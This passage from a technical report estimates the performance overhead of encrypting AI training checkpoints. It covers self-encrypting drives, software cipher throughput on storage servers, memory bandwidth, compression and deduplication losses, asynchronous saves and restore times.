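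Each self-encrypting drive has its own encryption hardware, so encryption capacity grows with the number of drives. To write the 17.5 TB in 60 seconds, each drive would have to handle 29 MB/s if there were 10,000 drives, or 292 MB/s if there were 1,000. Most hard drives can't sustain 292 MB/s even without encryption, so an owner with 1,000 of them would need flash or more drives.

Setting a credential on a drive that encrypts by default should not slow the drive down, so a speed test on a new one already includes any time its encryption layer adds.

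Encrypting in software on the storage servers concentrates the work on fewer machines. This is harmless with 50 servers, but TuringData's system wrote about 110 GB/s through each of its three storage nodes. At that rate, each node would need nearly seven cores for XTS. CBC would need about 135, more than many servers have.

On dense servers like these, memory bandwidth may limit encryption before the cores do. Encryption software usually reads each byte from memory and writes the encrypted version back, so 110 GB/s of checkpoint data could add 220 GB/s of memory traffic. An Emerald Rapids processor with all eight memory channels in use can move at most about 358 GB/s, and network and drive transfers use some of that. In a mailing-list message, Biggers (2025) estimated that a whole Emerald Rapids processor could encrypt up to 1,100 GB/s with AES-128-XTS, three times what its memory could supply.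 OpenBenchmarking.org's *OpenSSL* page lists a higher average of 3.17 TB/s for AES-256-GCM on machines with 256 Granite Rapids cores, but the test repeatedly encrypts a small block of data that stays in the processor's cache, so memory speed hardly affects the result.

Client-side encryption spreads the work most widely, but it can interfere with features that make storage faster or cheaper. Encrypted data looks random, so a storage system can't compress it. If the system would normally shrink a 14 TB checkpoint by 20 percent, it has to write the full 14 TB instead of 11.2 TB. That takes a quarter longer, which is a much bigger delay than the encryption itself causes. Client software can avoid this by compressing the data before encrypting it, but that adds work on the training hosts.

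Deduplication becomes less effective in the same way. A deduplicating storage system keeps one copy of identical blocks, which saves space when part of a model does not change between saves. If the client gives each checkpoint file its own key, identical weights produce different encrypted data, and the system stores them again.

Some clusters can also move data between an accelerator's memory and storage without going through the host's memory. Encryption on the host's processor rules this out, because the data has to pass through the host. This makes little difference to background saves, which copy the checkpoint into host memory anyway, but it may slow restores. With HS or HH, both encryption layers are at the storage end, so direct transfers still work.

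### Overheads beyond the cipher

All the per-core speeds come from tests of the cipher alone, on single machines with no drives involved. A real product also has to copy data, divide it into sectors and wait for other parts of the system.

The CryptoTensors prototype, tested on only one server with a hard drive, gives some idea of the difference. The cipher accounted for 22 percent of the time that encryption added to a save. If that ratio held for the 14 TB checkpoint, a layer using XTS would need about 65 cores instead of 14.4. Spread over 50 storage servers, this is still only 1.3 cores each.

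The sector size can matter just as much for software disk encryption. Before the Linux kernel can use the fast AES instructions, it may have to save the state of the running program and restore it afterwards. Biggers measured this overhead at up to 290 nanoseconds on an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor. Encrypting a 512-byte sector took another 75 nanoseconds, so in the worst case each sector takes 365 nanoseconds and the speed falls to 1.4 GB/s per core. The cluster would then need 166 cores, or 3.3 for each storage server. With the 4,096-byte sectors that Biggers recommends, the kernel saves and restores the state once for eight times as much data. Checkpoints are large files, so an owner gains nothing from smaller sectors and should set the larger size before writing any data.

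Dm-crypt normally queues requests for other threads to process, which made sense when drives were slow but adds another noticeable delay on fast flash. Linux now has settings that skip these queues. They are worth testing on flash storage, though an owner using an approved product has to check that its evaluated configuration allows them.

Separate encryption processors can make encryption slower. Biggers compared ordinary processor code with Intel QuickAssist, an encryption engine built into some Intel server processors. On the Emerald Rapids server, QuickAssist encrypted 289 MB/s, one fifty-sixth of the speed of the processor core. The test sent one 4,096-byte request at a time, as fscrypt does. QuickAssist would do better with many requests at once, but fscrypt on a Lustre client would have been slow for the same reason as the test. Biggers proposed that fscrypt stop using such engines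 altogether.

His other reason was reliability. He cites drivers that encrypted or decrypted data incorrectly, and dm-crypt users whose data was corrupted. For a checkpoint, such a fault could be worse than a slow write, because operators might not discover it until they tried to restore.

Biggers found that inline engines work much better. They encrypt data on its way to the drive, which avoids sending it to a separate device and back to memory. Some network cards and storage processors can encrypt in a similar way. On a checkpoint system, they are most useful where the storage servers are short of memory bandwidth or where direct transfers would bypass the host. The owner would still have to check that this encryption is on the Components List before counting it as a layer.

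The added time depends heavily on the equipment, so the owner should measure it by saving the same checkpoint with no software encryption, with each software layer alone, and with both. The test should use full-size pieces and real training hosts, and run long enough to fill any caches.

### Saving while training continues

In the simplest kind of checkpointing, every accelerator waits until the whole checkpoint is in storage. If each save takes 60 seconds, saving every three hours takes about 0.6 percent of the training time, and saving every five minutes takes 20 percent. Encryption that made each save 10 percent slower would raise those shares by 0.06 and 2 percentage points.

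Asynchronous checkpointing avoids most of this delay because training pauses only while the checkpoint is copied into host memory, then resumes while the data is written to storage. Neither encryption layer lengthens the pause as long as the software encrypts the data after the copy.

If the write may take ten minutes, the required speed falls to 23.3 GB/s. Across the entire cluster, a software layer then needs 1.4 cores for XTS, about 2 for GCM and about 29 for CBC. Even with CBC, each of the 50 storage servers would use little more than half a core.

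A ten-minute write is too slow for a cluster that saves every five minutes. Such a cluster writes 47 GB/s on average however the operators schedule the writes, so XTS would need 2.9 cores. If the storage can't keep up, unfinished checkpoints accumulate until host memory runs out.

Slow background writes also increase the training time lost to each failure. A checkpoint can't be used for recovery until all of it is in storage, because a server that fails may lose its piece. On average, a failure therefore loses the write time plus half the interval between saves. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days. If each write took ten minutes instead of one, each interruption would lose nine more minutes, for a total of 63 hours, or nearly 5 percent of that period.

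| Write time without encryption | Extra work lost over 54 days if encryption makes writes 10 percent slower |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 42 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 7 hours |

An owner should therefore keep writes fast even when training does not wait for them. Keeping a copy of each piece in a second server's memory would reduce the loss, since the cluster could recover from most single failures without the stored checkpoint. However, these copies use memory and put more plaintext weights outside both encryption layers.

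### Restoring a checkpoint

During a restore, no host can resume training until every host has its data, so any time added by decryption delays the whole cluster.

Decryption is about as fast as encryption. Biggers found very similar speeds in both directions for XTS, and BoringSSL's figure for GCM on Emerald Rapids is slightly higher for decryption, at 12,180 MB/s. CBC slows decryption much less than encryption because the processor already has all the encrypted blocks and can decrypt many at once.

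If the stages of a restore overlap, the slowest one sets the speed, so a second layer of encryption does not double the time. The storage servers can remove the outer layer from one part of a file while the training hosts remove the inner layer from the part before it. In the 60-second example, the slowest stage is usually the drives or the network. Each of the 1,000 hosts receives 14 GB at 233 MB/s, and a single core could decrypt the data nearly 70 times faster than it arrives.

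The delay is longer if the software waits for all the data before it starts decrypting. At the full speed of XTS, this would add 0.9 seconds. A host would need 20 seconds for its 14 GB if it ran only as fast as the CryptoTensors prototype did when loading its largest model, so a restore would take 80 seconds instead of 60. Over all the interruptions in Meta's run, the extra 20 seconds would add up to about 2.3 hours, or 0.2 percent of the training time.

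Read speed should be tested separately, because it can differ a lot from write speed. Everpure's system took 17.74 seconds to write the simulated checkpoint and 28.99 seconds to read it. StorageReview gives two read speeds for this 30-node system, 833.0 and 588.3 GiB/s, and lists the lower one for the 1.25-trillion-parameter test. TuringData's system read at 539.9 GiB/s, much faster than it wrote.

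With client-side encryption, loading a finished model onto many machines takes more computation than loading a checkpoint for training. A training host decrypts only its own piece of the checkpoint, but if 1,000 hosts each need all 2 TB of working weights, each has to decrypt all of it. This would take one core just over two minutes with XTS. A host with a 400-gigabit connection would receive the weights in 40 seconds, so it would need about three cores to keep up. If the storage servers handle the encryption instead, they can decrypt the weights once, keep the plaintext in memory and send it to every host that requests it.

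Decryption adds little to the delay after a power cut. The 500 storage servers in the earlier example took between 13 minutes and five hours to unlock, depending on the method, and decrypting the checkpoint would add only seconds.
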